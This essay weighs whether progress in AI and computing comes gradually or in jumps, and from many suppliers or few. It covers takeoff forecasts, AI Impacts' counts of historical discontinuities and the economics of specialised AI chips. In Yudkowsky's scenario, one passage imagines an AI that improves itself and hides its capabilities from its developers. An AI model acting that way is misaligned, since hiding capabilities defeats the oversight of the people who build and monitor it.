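# Gradual or sudden, diversified or consolidated: the shape of progress in computing and AI

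## What do gradual, sudden, diversified and consolidated mean, and who expects which?

Forecasters who look a few decades ahead in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether progress will be gradual, coming in steady steps, or sudden, coming in jumps. They also disagree about whether it will be diversified across many technologies, companies and users or consolidated in a few. People often answer both questions at once, as though sudden change had to come from one place and gradual change from everywhere.

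History has examples of all four combinations. The atomic bomb came suddenly, from a single government project. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without loss at temperatures physicists had thought far too warm, also came suddenly. The record temperature stood near 23 kelvin from 1973 until 1986 and passed 90 kelvin early in 1987, but within months laboratories in several countries were making the new compounds and their own variants. Large passenger jets have gradually become more economical, while the number of manufacturers has shrunk until Boeing and Airbus hold nearly the whole market. Programming languages have also improved gradually, but there are hundreds of them, made by universities, companies and volunteers.

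### Pace: the frontier, the price and adoption

Progress is gradual when it stays close to what the earlier trend would predict. Gradual progress can be fast. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly thirtyfold every ten years, and this was gradual because people could have predicted it by extending the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the trend, and its size is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the old rate.

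A claim that a technology is gradual or sudden has to specify what is being measured. One possibility is the frontier, which is the best performance available at a given date, whether or not anyone outside a laboratory can use it. For AI, one measure of the frontier is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The frontier can advance much faster in one field than in a neighbouring one. The essay *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after about three hours of training. Waymo's cars had been in development for about twenty years, and in 2025 they still did not carry passengers on freeways or in snow.

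Price can change even when the frontier does not. Reading one human genome cost about 7 million dollars in late 2007. Two years later, after laboratories switched to a new type of sequencing machine, the same product cost about 70,000 dollars.

Adoption, the third quantity, is the extent to which people and firms use a technology. Even this can look sudden when measured by the number of users but gradual when measured by hours of use. *Lab vs. Life* cites a survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

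### Spread: kinds, suppliers and users

"Diversified" means spread over many, and "consolidated" means gathered in one or a few. The terms can describe kinds of technology, suppliers or users, and these can change separately. A general-purpose processor, such as the central processor of a PC, runs any program reasonably well, while a specialised processor, such as a graphics or AI chip, does a narrower range of work faster or more cheaply. If computing moves from general-purpose processors to a dozen kinds of specialised ones, the technology has diversified, even if one company makes them all. Users can also diversify without any change in the number of suppliers. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so one developer's release can reach thousands of independent users.

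The variety of products can grow while the number of companies selling them shrinks. A town that once had ten food shops, including a butcher, a baker and a fishmonger, may now have three supermarkets, each owned by a different company. The supermarkets stock far more kinds of food than the ten shops did.

Economists measure concentration among suppliers with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), or concentration index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If each of the ten shops had a tenth of the trade, the index was ten times 10², or 1,000. If the three supermarkets have 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it is 2,500 plus 900 plus 400, or 3,800. The scale runs from near 0, for a great many small suppliers, to 10,000, for one supplier with the whole market. The shares are squared so that the largest firms get the most weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized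 firms that would give the same index. That number is ten for the old shops and about 2.6 for the supermarkets. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose that only one of the ten shops sold meat. The index for meat alone was then 10,000 before the supermarkets arrived. If the supermarkets divide the meat trade as they divide the rest, their arrival lowered that index to 3,800, while the index for all groceries nearly quadrupled. The same ambiguity arises in computing, where a company may dominate AI chips but have a modest share of all processors.

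### Who expects what

Much of the argument about AI concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. "Slow" takeoff has at least two meanings. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only economic statistics, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

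Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth far faster than the world as a whole has ever had. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four, it must grow by about 19 per cent a year. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could therefore easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

The usual labels also combine pace and spread. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. Only the first half of each description concerns pace. A large firm is still one supplier, so even his continuous case does not specify how many companies would be at the frontier.

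Christiano expects change to be continuous but very fast. He thinks AI that is "merely very powerful" will transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists. He isn't certain of this, and the essayist Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His view implies that if overwhelming AI is about to arrive in 2035, world economic growth should already be far above anything on record in the preceding years.

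Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects no such warning in the statistics. In his 2021 written exchange with Christiano, he objected to the suggestion that people like him foresee growth leaping from 3 to 3,000 per cent a year. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent until everyone dies within seconds. He grants that some step in the process will always look continuous and that weaker systems will come before the decisive one, but he denies that those weaker systems must have a proportionate effect on the world. As an example, he describes a system ahead of all others, which its developers set to improving itself and which learns to hide what it can do, though he calls this only one possibility. By 2035, then, he would expect either an economy much like today's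 or human extinction.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate. He expects gradual progress from many contributors, with improvements spreading between firms through trade and copying, so that no single project gets far ahead. Alexander adds that Hanson thought AI would begin as uploads, which are software copies of particular people's brains, and that the faster progress of machine learning has made this less likely. Hanson's expectation of dispersed progress could still hold without uploads. In 2035 it would mean many competing AI suppliers, each good at some things, in an economy whose growth had not yet departed from its past trend.

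Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gives the clearest dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the computing power that a dollar buys and found a smooth curve across five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, with the rate of growth also rising. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with far greater machine intelligence by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). On this timeline, human-level machines will have existed for six years by 2035, and almost everyone will be able to afford them. He expects these changes to continue the existing curve, so they are not a discontinuity in the sense defined above.

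*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, reaches similar dates by another route, research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, say that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research. Each gives a year by which he thinks there is an even chance of "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. The years are 2030, 2033 and 2035.

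They made that statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who expect AI's large effects on the economy and society to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the course of a technology into invention, innovation (the making of usable products), adoption, and diffusion (the changes in organisations, laws and habits that wide use requires). Progress can be sudden in invention and still gradual in diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a startling new model nor a disappointing one is evidence for or against their view.

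Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 in detail, and think such scenarios are useful only to people who already hold the opposing view. In Asterisk, however, they accept that AI systems may outscore expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. They also concede that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, their view would have failed or lost its usefulness. That concession matters because ordinary economic growth in 2035 would fit both their view and Yudkowsky's, so growth alone would not settle the question.

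Kapoor and Narayanan are less often quoted on how AI will spread among suppliers. In May 2026 they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the core techniques of AI are well known, that it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that rivals, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. So they expect knowledge of how to build AI to spread among suppliers much sooner than its use spreads through the economy. They also make an exception to slow adoption for attackers, who can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to change its procedures.

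### Bhidé and the many players

Amar Bhidé, a professor at Columbia University, has made the most general case that technological change is both gradual and diversified. In *The Venturesome Economy* (2008), he argued that important technologies evolve through what he calls a massively multiplayer game, a long process with many participants, which nobody can direct from above. He applied the argument to AI in an article for Project Syndicate that the Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor reprinted. His examples there include steam engines, aeroplanes, computers, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines. He rejects both Joseph Schumpeter's "gales of creative destruction" and later theories of disruptive breakthroughs.

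Bhidé argues against comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He considers the Manhattan Project an exception, a military programme run at great speed under one command for fear of a German bomb. AI is a loose family of techniques, including pattern recognition and language processing, with no such central command. Developers have worked on these techniques for more than seven decades and put them into cameras, scanners, fuel-injection systems, film effects and web searches, usually without announcement. Given this history, AI's celebrated moments look less sudden. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after an IBM researcher wrote a first chess program. Its successor, Watson, won a million dollars in 2011 but then failed commercially, and in 2022 IBM sold its health business for a fraction of what it had invested.

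Bhidé also offers a reason to expect halting progress. Machine learning needs reliable feedback, which requires unambiguous outcomes from a stable process. Chess meets these conditions, but human intentions don't, because they are often vague and apt to change. This explanation is the most useful part of the article because it indicates where to expect rapid progress in AI and where not to, and the contrast between AlphaZero and Waymo fits it well. His complaints about chatbots are weaker evidence, and his larger argument does not depend on them. He found that checking chatbots' answers took more time than they saved him, but one person's experience with a product soon becomes outdated when its makers keep replacing it.

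Bhidé treats "gradual" and "diffused" as a single property, but his examples support them unevenly. The forty years before Deep Blue are evidence about pace, though that history comes largely from one company's account of itself. The cameras and fuel-injection systems are evidence about the spread of uses. Neither is evidence of how many suppliers will be at the frontier. The steam engine, first on his own list, shows that uses can spread widely while one firm controls the best technology. Until 1800, James Watt's patent gave his firm control of the most efficient design, while other builders kept making older engines and customers in many trades found uses for both.

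Bhidé names no year, and he allows that a breakthrough may someday widen what AI is good for. His account implies that by 2035 many more products will contain AI, many firms and customers will have adapted it to their own purposes, and courts and legislatures will have adjusted the rules piece by piece. It would count against his account if, before then, one developer's system took over work in many unrelated trades within a year or two, with little adaptation by the people in those trades.

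## How often has technology advanced in jumps?

Forecasters on both sides of the argument about AI appeal to the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) tries to count the jumps in that history. It was meant to give forecasters a base rate, the frequency of jumps across technologies in general, which they could then adjust for anything peculiar to AI.

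### Counting jumps in years of progress

The researchers took historical records of quantities such as the longest bridge span or the fastest Atlantic crossing. For each new entry, they estimated the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years the gain would have taken at that rate. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

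They looked for jumps of more than ten years of progress and called those of at least a hundred years large. They also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

*Discontinuous progress in history*, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2020), covers 38 trends, 20 of which contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Sixty-three events caused these jumps, but only ten caused a robust jump of more than a hundred years. The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the superconductor that passed 90 kelvin in 1987, and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris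 in the First World War. Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 occurred in trends so noisy or so thinly documented that a departure from them was not very surprising.

These rates are presumably upper bounds, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even in this selection, the average trend had only one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give any single trend about a 3 per cent chance of one over three decades. That figure may be too low for a modern technology, because most of the jumps came after 1800 and the average includes long stretches of ancient and medieval history, when change was slow and records were poor. But jumps have not obviously become more frequent since 1800. Of the nine robust events after 1900, seven had happened by 1960.

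Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend. The rest came from smaller steps, or from jumps that the researchers could not clearly distinguish from the trend.

### How thresholds produce jumps

Over roughly the thousand years before 1945, the best explosives improved only from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best weapons of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT.

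AI Impacts counts the 1945 jump in explosive power as about 7,000 years of progress. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since explosive power quadrupling every thousand years would have taken about 5,600 years to rise from 2 to 4,500. Transistors per chip, doubling every two years, would have grown by the same factor in about 22 years. An advance of a given size therefore represents far fewer years of progress in a fast field than in a slow one, which makes it less surprising that AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications capacity, chess programs or image recognition.

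The jump to nuclear weapons was so large partly because they used new physics. Chemical explosives release the energy that binds atoms to each other, while nuclear fission releases the far greater energy held inside the atomic nucleus. A nuclear explosion also needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others, and the reaction dies out below a certain critical mass of material. Because of this threshold, engineers could not start with a nuclear bomb three times as powerful as TNT and improve it year by year.

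Grace warns against confusing two kinds of suddenness. When people compare AI to the atomic bomb, they often have in mind a pile of nuclear material that is nearly inert until someone adds a little more, and then becomes extremely reactive. That change within a single pile is different from the historical leap in the power of explosive weapons between 1940 and 1945, and either could have occurred without the other.

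A sudden increase in spending might produce a sudden advance in any field, which also complicates the case of nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think the bomb plausible only around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of its 1943 output on it. But the prospect of a large advance may have attracted the money, since there is little point in spending small sums every year on a project that clearly needs an enormous one.

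The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic did not require new physics or a national project. Steamships took more than ten days to cross in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, and liners kept getting slightly faster after that. Aeroplanes were improving much more quickly, but they could not yet cross the ocean, so they had no effect on the record crossing time.

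The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required at least about 1,600 miles.

Designers gradually extended that range, and the war hastened their work. In May 1919 an American seaplane flew to Britain with six stops in 23 days, nearly four times as long as a steamship took in the 1870s. The next month, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was around four times that of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump of 351 years. That one flight added 16 years of gains in aeroplane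 speed to the record.

The airspeed record, which covers aircraft wherever they fly, had no such jump in 1919. Between 1903 and 1976, it jumped by more than ten years only once, with a British jet in 1956.

With missiles, range and speed are linked even more closely. A ballistic missile has no thrust once its engines stop, so it must already be going very fast to cross an ocean. By Grace's estimate, the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' list of crossings up to 1945 flew at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 reached about 10,000 knots in its first successful test in August 1957, which put it some 500 years ahead of the trend. Grace points out that an observer could have forecast this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds and the distance determined how fast a rocket had to be to cross the Atlantic.

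Four of the ten large, robust events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks and partly reflects that ocean's width.

### Steps in electronic components

Most of AI Impacts' cases are famous machines. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses a much larger and more ordinary sample, about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of the electronics distributors DigiKey and Mouser. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change.

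They followed one specification at a time, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they found the level that only the best 1 per cent of products exceeded, and they took the highest level reached so far as the frontier. A year counted as an advance if it raised the frontier to more than 1.26 times its previous level. (For specifications in which lower is better, such as leakage current, they reversed the scale.)

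M'Hamdi and Jeong chose 29 specifications by hand for their main analysis. These had 63 episodes of advance, or unbroken runs of advance years, and 49 of the episodes (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. They also examined all 73 three-year periods that began with an advance and had complete data. On average, the first year brought 79.3 per cent of the period's total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

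The method accounts for much of both percentages, so they are weaker evidence for jumps than they seem. If progress were even, the first of three years would bring 33 per cent of the gain. Comparing the percentages with that figure is unfair because each period, by definition, begins with a year that brings a gain of at least 26 per cent, while the next two years may bring none.

A fairer comparison is with what chance alone would produce. In a wider sample of 204 specifications, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 per cent. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89 per cent of episodes would last a single year, because no advance would follow in the next. The observed share is lower, at 77.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it gives no sign that advances are more isolated than chance would make them.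 Chance would also produce a high first-year share, because about four in five of the three-year periods would contain no second advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their case for punctuated equilibrium still needs comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

Their threshold also leaves out steady progress. A specification that improved by 20 per cent every year would grow sixfold in a decade, but none of that growth would count as an advance. They define the frontier as the best level so far, which can never fall, so one good year followed by two weaker ones appears as a step and then a plateau. Where a year has too few products to measure, the gains of several years can appear as a single gain.

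A counted advance may also be small by AI Impacts' standards. If a specification had been improving by 10 per cent a year, a 1.26-fold step equals less than two and a half years of progress. The catalogues are good evidence that component makers improve their products unevenly from year to year, but weak evidence about jumps equal to decades of progress.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also measured how many products come close to the frontier, which shows the spread of products rather than the pace of progress. In the median specification, only 1.46 per cent of product records reached three-quarters of the frontier level. A low figure was to be expected, since the best 1 per cent of products set the frontier, but only 4.35 per cent reached even half the frontier level, which is more telling. Manufacturers evidently still offer a wide range of parts far below the best, though each catalogue entry counts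 equally however many units the part sells.

At least in these catalogues, knowing how the best products were divided among suppliers did not help to predict when the next advance would come. M'Hamdi and Jeong first forecast advances from the past movement of the frontier alone, then added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including the number of manufacturers with leading products and how often those manufacturers changed. The added indicators made the forecasts slightly worse.

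*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), an earlier study by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, followed 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. As M'Hamdi and Jeong note, it also found that performance rose in steps, with periods of little improvement between them. Sood and Tellis found, too, that rival technologies could overtake each other more than once, or never. Many writers on innovation at the time believed that a technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that a new technology overtakes the old one permanently. The findings suggest that a firm that abandons an old technology because it has stopped improving may do so shortly before the technology's next step.

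### The choice of measure and time scale

The jump in explosives largely disappears when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. One possible reason is that people search hardest for improvements in the measures they care about most, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests. If there are many small improvements to find, those measures will rise smoothly.

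The wider collection fits this idea. Grace separates features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other measures, such as an industry's total output and basic physical measurements. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. A ship's size is usually only one of many qualities a buyer cares about, and a builder willing to sacrifice the others can produce a startling record. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and its owners never filled its holds.

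A small change in how progress is defined can determine whether an advance counts as a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a jump of more than 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. If ships had been growing by a constant percentage each year, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the tonnage of British warships had been growing by a rising percentage, and a curve that allows for this reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years. Nuclear weapons depart from the earlier trend in explosives on any plausible curve, though a straight line would put them about three million years ahead instead of several thousand.

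Some researchers doubt that performance jumps at all. Park and Magee (2016) reviewed earlier work in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* and concluded that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. In their view, every field of technology improves exponentially over the long term, and an apparent jump in a fast-moving field may only mean that data points are missing. This is a fair objection to some of AI Impacts' cases. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins appear as jumps of more than a thousand years each, and AI Impacts suspects that it lacks records of the machines in between. The objection is much weaker for the bomb or the flight of 1919, because historians are unlikely to have overlooked intermediate nuclear weapons or earlier non-stop crossings.

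Park and Magee's case is stronger for the long term, where a jump can disappear depending on the period chosen. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated the whole history as one straight line, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided the same records into several shorter trends. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and around the time of the first jet-powered cars the rate rose to 164 miles an hour each year. A forecaster who knew only the earlier trend would have been badly surprised, even though the new records look unremarkable on a line drawn afterwards through the whole period.

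Jumps often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress. One exception is ship size, where about forty years passed after the Great Eastern before anyone built a larger ship.

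## Are processors splitting into many specialised kinds?

General-purpose processors improved very quickly for decades, then much more slowly from about 2005. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018), Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Svenja Spanuth of RWTH Aachen University argue that this slowdown is splitting computing among many kinds of specialised chip. Whether the design and manufacture of chips is also being split among many companies is a separate question, with a different answer.

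### How one kind of chip became universal

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new firm, for a calculator chip. The usual solution was a circuit that could only do the calculator's sums. Intel instead built a small programmable processor, the 4004 of 1971, which had many possible buyers because it could do other jobs with different software.

Each better and cheaper processor attracted buyers from new industries, whose purchases helped to finance the next one. Economists call a technology with such wide uses a general-purpose technology. A specialised chip with a few thousand users had no comparable income, and any lead it had soon disappeared. From 2000 to 2004, the performance per dollar of general-purpose chips grew by 48 per cent a year, fast enough to make up a tenfold deficit in about six years.

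Thompson and Spanuth contrast this with the electric motor. Around 1917, Hamilton Beach sold an $11.50 "home motor" that could drive several household appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors improved too slowly for one cheap design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so today each appliance has its own.

### Why improvement slowed

Moore's law is the usual name for the doubling of transistors per chip every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965 as a doubling every year. He revised the period to two years in 1975.

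Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974, explains why smaller transistors also made chips faster. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage fall by half, four transistors fit where one did. Each uses a quarter of the power and switches twice as fast, so the chip does far more work without getting hotter.

This stopped around 2005, because transistors leak too much current when they are off if the voltage is lowered further. Manufacturers could keep adding transistors, but they could no longer make the whole chip faster with each generation. On a standard test of processor performance, the annual gain fell from 52 per cent in 1985–2005 to 22 per cent afterwards. In official American price statistics, the annual gain in performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent to 29 per cent in 2004–2008 and 8 per cent in 2008–2013.

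The last of these figures is disputed. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel have argued that a change in Intel's pricing distorted the official index, and that quality-adjusted prices kept falling quickly. The performance test still shows a slowdown, but a milder one.

The cost of a factory for the newest chips rose by 11 per cent a year for 25 years, reaching about 7 billion dollars in 2017, while the chip market grew by about 5 per cent a year. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the cycle had reversed. Slower improvement reduced sales, which left less money for the next improvement, and buyers who moved to specialised chips reduced that money further.

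### When a specialised chip pays

A general-purpose processor uses much of its chip area to handle unpredictable work, while a specialised one can use that area for more arithmetic. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, an Intel server processor did 28 calculations at once, while an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) did 3,584, at roughly a third of the clock speed. The GPU is much faster on work that divides into many similar, predictable pieces, but slower on other work.

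The drawback is the fixed cost of designing the chip and preparing to make it. In 2018 this was about 30 million dollars with older manufacturing technology and 80 million with the newest.

The model gives a buyer the choice between one specialised chip and, for the same money, a series of general-purpose chips that improve over time. The specialised chip is S times as fast as the first general-purpose chip and stays at that speed. General-purpose chips improve by a fraction g each year. If T is the number of years over which the two choices cost the same, the specialised chip does S × T units of work in that time. Adding up the work of the general-purpose chips over the same years, and dividing both totals by T, gives the condition under which specialising pays:

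S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), where r = ln(1 + g)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the T years, compared with the first of them.

T depends on how many specialised chips share the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume that any chip costs 50 dollars to produce. A general-purpose chip has another 50 dollars of fixed cost, and its owner replaces it after four years. A specialised chip has its share of 30 million dollars. If the maker produces N of them, and both kinds have the same profit margin, then

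T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/N) / 100

If 83,000 specialised chips are made, each costs 411 dollars, including about 361 dollars of the fixed cost. The same money would buy 4.1 general-purpose chips, enough for 16.5 years. If general-purpose chips get 48 per cent faster each year, the newest one at the end of that time is more than 600 times as fast as the first, and the average speed over the whole period is about 100 times that of the first. A specialised chip designed in 2000–2004 therefore needed a hundredfold speed-up. If they get only 8 per cent faster each year, the newest is 3.5 times as fast as the first and the average is about twice as fast, so a twofold speed-up was enough in 2008–2013.

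The model also gives the number of chips needed for other speed-ups:

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed, 2000–2004 | Chips needed, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The effect is real, but the example exaggerates it, because hardly anyone keeps a processor for 16.5 years. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled by the research group Epoch AI. If the owner scraps the specialised chip after five years and compares the work done per dollar, with the same costs and 83,000 chips, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold in the earlier period and fourfold in the later one. The result also depends on the disputed figure of 8 per cent a year. At 22 per cent, the necessary speed-up is about eightfold even over the original 16.5 years.

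Rewriting software adds to the cost of switching to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that it costs 11 dollars a line, or about 1 million dollars for a program of 100,000 lines and 500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. The same expense discourages people from switching back if general-purpose chips start to improve faster.

### The fast lane and the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth say that work enters the "fast lane" if it suits specialised hardware and has enough users to cover the fixed cost. Google's AI work met both conditions. In 2013 the company calculated that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It spent 15 months and an estimated tens of millions of dollars developing the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that runs only neural networks. Google said the gain was equivalent to seven years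 of Moore's law, which is less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

Other work stays on general-purpose chips, which improve less each year. Databases have many users, but their work is hard to predict or do in parallel. If two people each try to withdraw 100 dollars from an account that holds 125, a chip that handled both requests at once would approve both. Climate models could run well on specialised chips, but there are too few climate modellers to pay for one. Other users might be numerous enough together but have no practical way to combine their orders. Cloud companies partly solve this problem by buying specialised chips and renting them out by the hour.

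The growth of AI chips since 2018 fits this account, but it is weak evidence that slower improvement in general-purpose chips caused the change. Thompson and Spanuth themselves think that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would probably have moved to specialised hardware anyway. Phones are weak evidence for a similar reason. By 2018 general-purpose processors took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip, but phone makers also specialised to save battery power. Stronger evidence would come from work that moved to specialised chips only because general-purpose chips were improving more slowly, but there is much less information about such work.

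### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's estimates of the AI computing power that five major designers shipped between April and June 2026. Nvidia shipped 62.5 per cent of the total, Google 25.4, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and Huawei 3.2. GPUs from Nvidia and AMD therefore made up about two-thirds of the new capacity, and the more specialised custom chips of Google and Amazon made up another 30 per cent.

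These figures are rough because Epoch AI counts the calculations a chip can do in theory, gives ranges that typically span a factor of two, and omits smaller designers. But if the figures are about right, AI computing has at least two important kinds of chip, and one supplier still provides more than half of the total capacity.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's lead is shrinking. The historian Chris Miller says in Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) that its share has slipped over the past year or so. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes the company extending its hold further into inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share at 58 per cent or more in every quarter since the start of 2025. Other estimates reach 90 per cent, partly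 because they measure different things. For example, Google uses many of its TPUs in its own data centres, where they add to computing power but not to chip sales.

Nvidia's profits give its customers a reason to design their own chips. Thompson and Spanuth's model leaves out this reason because it assumes equal profit margins. According to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a top Nvidia chip sells for about 30,000 dollars and the company's margin is about 75 per cent. A customer that could get an equally useful chip at the cost of production would save about 22,500 dollars on each, and would recover the 80 million dollars of fixed costs after about 3,600 chips, however fast general-purpose processors improved. Actual savings are smaller, because design partners such as Broadcom also take a profit and design costs may have risen since 2018, but the largest cloud companies buy far more than 3,600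 chips.

Plans for the next few years are more varied than current shipments. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan added up the computing capacity in deals that leading AI developers had announced for 2026 and later. According to his revised figures, reported in Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026), Nvidia has 28 per cent of this capacity, custom chips made with Broadcom 23, AMD 18, Amazon 16, Google 14 and the start-up Cerebras 2. The concentration index for these shares is about 2,100, against about 4,600 for the shipments of spring 2026. The two indices are only loosely comparable, because Cembalest counts gigawatts of electricity, covers only some buyers, and includes projects that companies may never finish.

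Many more AI chips have been designed than have succeeded as products. Huxiu cites a count by Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. In 2017 a similar but less thorough count found at least 12 start-ups. Most of the newcomers have not yet sold enough chips to show up in market-share figures.

The spread of Arm and RISC-V has given general-purpose processors more designers than they had when Intel dominated PCs and servers. Both are instruction sets, the basic commands that software uses to control a processor. Arm licenses its designs to other companies. Nearly all smartphones use them, Apple began moving its Mac computers from Intel to Arm processors in 2020, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed Arm processors for their servers. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free for anyone to use and extend.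 Although most Arm and RISC-V processors are general-purpose, their spread also makes specialising easier, since a company can add its own circuits to a ready-made design.

### Few suppliers beneath the designs

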